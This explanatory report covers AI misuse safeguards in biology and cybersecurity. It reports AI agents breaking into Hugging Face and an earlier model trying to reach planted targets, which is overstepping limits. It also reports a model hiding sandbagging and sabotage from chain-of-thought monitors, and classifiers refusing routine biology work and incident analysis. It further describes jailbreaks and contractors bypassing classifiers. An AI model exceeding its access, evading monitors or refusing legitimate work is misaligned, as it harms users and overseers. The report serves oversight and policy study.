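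Anthropic's expert advisers thought a model would add most to the risk by helping with long, error-prone work that requires many questions. Anthropic therefore focused its classifiers on universal jailbreaks, which could provide answers throughout a project, rather than on keeping every dangerous fact from users. It was less concerned about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, because the resulting answers would be of little help.

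A second set of monitors reviews conversations afterwards. These monitors can be more accurate because they do not have to work in real time, but they cannot stop an answer in progress. They also show how often the classifiers miss something or block legitimate work. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report universal jailbreaks. By May 2025, the bounty and other tests had revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them. The company aims to reinforce its classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak.

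Monitoring has since caught misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Some users had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic banned and reported accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Such monitoring can cut a project short, but the user keeps any answers already received.

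Some scientists have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from particular classifier actions after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's usage rules. Monitoring continues, and Anthropic can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

The remaining ASL-3 measures restrict Anthropic's own staff and systems. The company added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Work laptops run only approved software.

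Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though in 2025 it called these limits preliminary. The approach works because the weights are so large. In a hypothetical case, a thief copying 2 terabytes of weights would need about 67 minutes at 500 megabytes a second, but more than four and a half days at 5 megabytes a second, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

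The ASL-3 security standard aims to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, among others. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

### OpenAI's safeguards for High biology

OpenAI's protections for ChatGPT agent were similar to Anthropic's. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the nonprofit NTI's biosecurity programme, explains that OpenAI sorted biological content into three levels. The system blocks direct requests for help with weapons. It usually gives only general answers to questions that could be dangerous but might also serve legitimate science. It usually allows basic explanations with minimal risk.

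OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid giving step-by-step instructions for risky work. Automated monitors pick out conversations about biology and check whether the answers go beyond what is allowed. Staff and automated systems also look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of help, which would give it many chances to notice the misuse.

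Nearly all of these measures restrict users. A historian or an accountant using ChatGPT agent would seldom encounter them, so OpenAI could treat the agent as High in biology and still sell it as a tool for everyday work. Teran praised the design but warned that its success would depend on how well it resisted jailbreaks and how fairly OpenAI vetted researchers who asked for wider access.

### OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cybersecurity

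Critical safeguards restrict OpenAI as well as its users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model that nobody had authorised. The model could take such actions before release, so the company also needed protections for its own training and internal use.

| Measure | Tier | Whom it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and blocking of dangerous requests | High biology, Critical cybersecurity | Users |
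| Stricter refusals for accounts judged to be higher risk | Critical cybersecurity | Some users |
| Advanced abilities limited to approved people | Critical cybersecurity | Users |
| Monitors that can stop the model's unauthorised actions | Critical cybersecurity | Users and OpenAI |
| Isolated systems and encrypted copies of the model | Critical cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| A behaviour check the model must pass before internal use | Critical cybersecurity | OpenAI |

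At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version also refuses more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures don't include the effect of the separate classifiers.

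The restrictions delayed OpenAI's work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused some training for two weeks and used the time to isolate its training systems, tighten network controls and expand monitoring. It also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so these delays were partly a response to the incident and partly preparation for a Critical model.

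OpenAI tested whether Astra would behave as the earlier agents had by giving it the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the break-in and planting tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. The result is encouraging, but it covers one kind of misbehaviour in a setting that OpenAI had designed around a known failure.

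Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less inclined than Sol to break rules, but if those tests are wrong, monitoring gives limited protection because it can miss a model that is trying to hide.

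The monitors also extend Critical safeguards to work unrelated to the danger that prompted them. OpenAI runs the monitors whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools, which takes significant computing power. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When that happens, a ChatGPT user may have to approve an action before the model continues, while for companies that build Astra into their own software, the task stops.

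### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on harmless requests, because harmless requests are much more common. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. About one blocked conversation in 1,050 would be dangerous. Reducing the wrongful blocks by 85% would still leave about 15,000.

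Anthropic accepted a particularly high rate of such errors when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It judged that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift, and it did not yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never asked about biology.

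A blocked request may still be answered, because the system sends it to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. A student might hardly notice the difference, but a researcher who needed Fable 5's extra ability would lose it.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced these transfers by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so the model is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, as Anthropic acknowledged.

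The 85% figure measures the drop in requests the system transfers, not the accuracy of its decisions. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications), but did not publish how often the classifier misses them. Harmful and beneficial requests are hard to separate precisely because they can involve the same work. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

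Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Broad filters therefore block less of what these scientists need, but access to the most dangerous help depends on Anthropic's vetting rather than its classifier.

Independent evidence suggests that blocking more requests does not always catch more threats. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on biology tasks. The models refused a significant share of routine work and still missed many threats that testers had disguised. According to the paper, this happens because refusals tend to depend on the wording of a request rather than the biology it involves. If so, developers could reduce both kinds of error at once with better classifiers.

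Cybersecurity has the same problem. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly classified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reported that the company turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such burdens weaken the case for adopting safeguards when the risk is uncertain, because that case depends on the burden being small compared with the harm prevented.

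### Eleven months without classifiers

A safeguard also has to be switched on to work. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, so it lasted for nearly all of the first year of ASL-3.

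The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers had no record of conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out people trying to make even known weapons. Under the written rules, an organisation needed Anthropic's approval and continued monitoring to get even a limited exemption.

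Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

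Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. Length matters because Anthropic's threat model concerns long projects, but the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges, so a long project could have been spread over many short conversations. The search also relied on a model to recognise dangerous requests, and the models in *BioSecBench-Refusal* often failed to recognise disguised ones. The review is good evidence against widespread open misuse, but weaker evidence against careful misuse by one person.

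In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. In August, the discovery led it to revise the February rating to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also said the gap made it more likely that other similar problems existed without its knowledge.

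In a smaller incident involving the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers, although Anthropic had judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1. An outsider alerted the company in April, and it contained the incident within 90 minutes. The Next Web reported that nobody took any model weights.

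The public knows about both failures because Anthropic disclosed them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* observes that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results. A lack of reported failures at another company therefore does not show that its safeguards worked.

### A missing layer in GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testers at SecureBio found a different weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave them several versions of the model, including one without the separate biological classifiers, which shows whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests. That version refused only 2.1% of test requests for help evading the safety checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier models tested in this way had refused all of them.

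The model could also carry out the requests it did not refuse. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version on 6 November, eleven days before the release. The corrected version refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers. Versions with the full production safeguards had always refused every request, so the flaw would have affected ordinary users only if the classifiers also failed.

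The missing layer was still important. Suppose the model and the classifiers each stop 95% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes are independent. Then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, get through. If the model stops only 2.1%, the figure rises to 0.979 × 0.05, or about 4.9%, nearly twenty times as many. But a request that gets past one layer may also get past the other, so the model's refusals probably add less than this. They are most valuable when the classifiers are off, as can happen for trusted users.

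The case also supports testing each layer separately. A test of the finished product would have shown 100% refusals both before and after the correction.

### Models that anyone can download

The safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT work because the companies run the models on their own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce classifiers, monitoring or account bans, and users can alter the model. Anthropic noted in 2025 that passing the ASL-3 misuse tests might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights.

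A 2026 study by RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, said that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could do it. They could then share the altered models with people who lack the skills to remove the safeguards themselves but might misuse the models.

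Some open models come with few safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests.

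A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, because the developer cannot rely on safeguards to contain them. OpenAI tried to make this argument in August 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The altered version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in biology.

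Such care is uncommon. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none, so the public has little evidence of what a determined person could make most of these models do.

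Banning open-weight models would also remove their benefits. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban them. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's investigation is an example. The companies accepted that open models carry real risks but wanted governments to address those risks in other ways.

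A closed model's safeguards can prevent less harm when an open model, or any other model without safeguards, offers similar abilities. They still limit misuse of any abilities that only the closed model has, so they are most useful when its lead is large.

Altered models do not remove the other obstacles to an attack. Guerra pointed out that a person would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND (2026) therefore proposed nine kinds of protection, and only three of them restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. The others include checks on people who buy biological materials, shared warnings about suspicious behaviour, and faster responses to outbreaks. Some would take years to build, and several would be much less effective if the United States acted alone.
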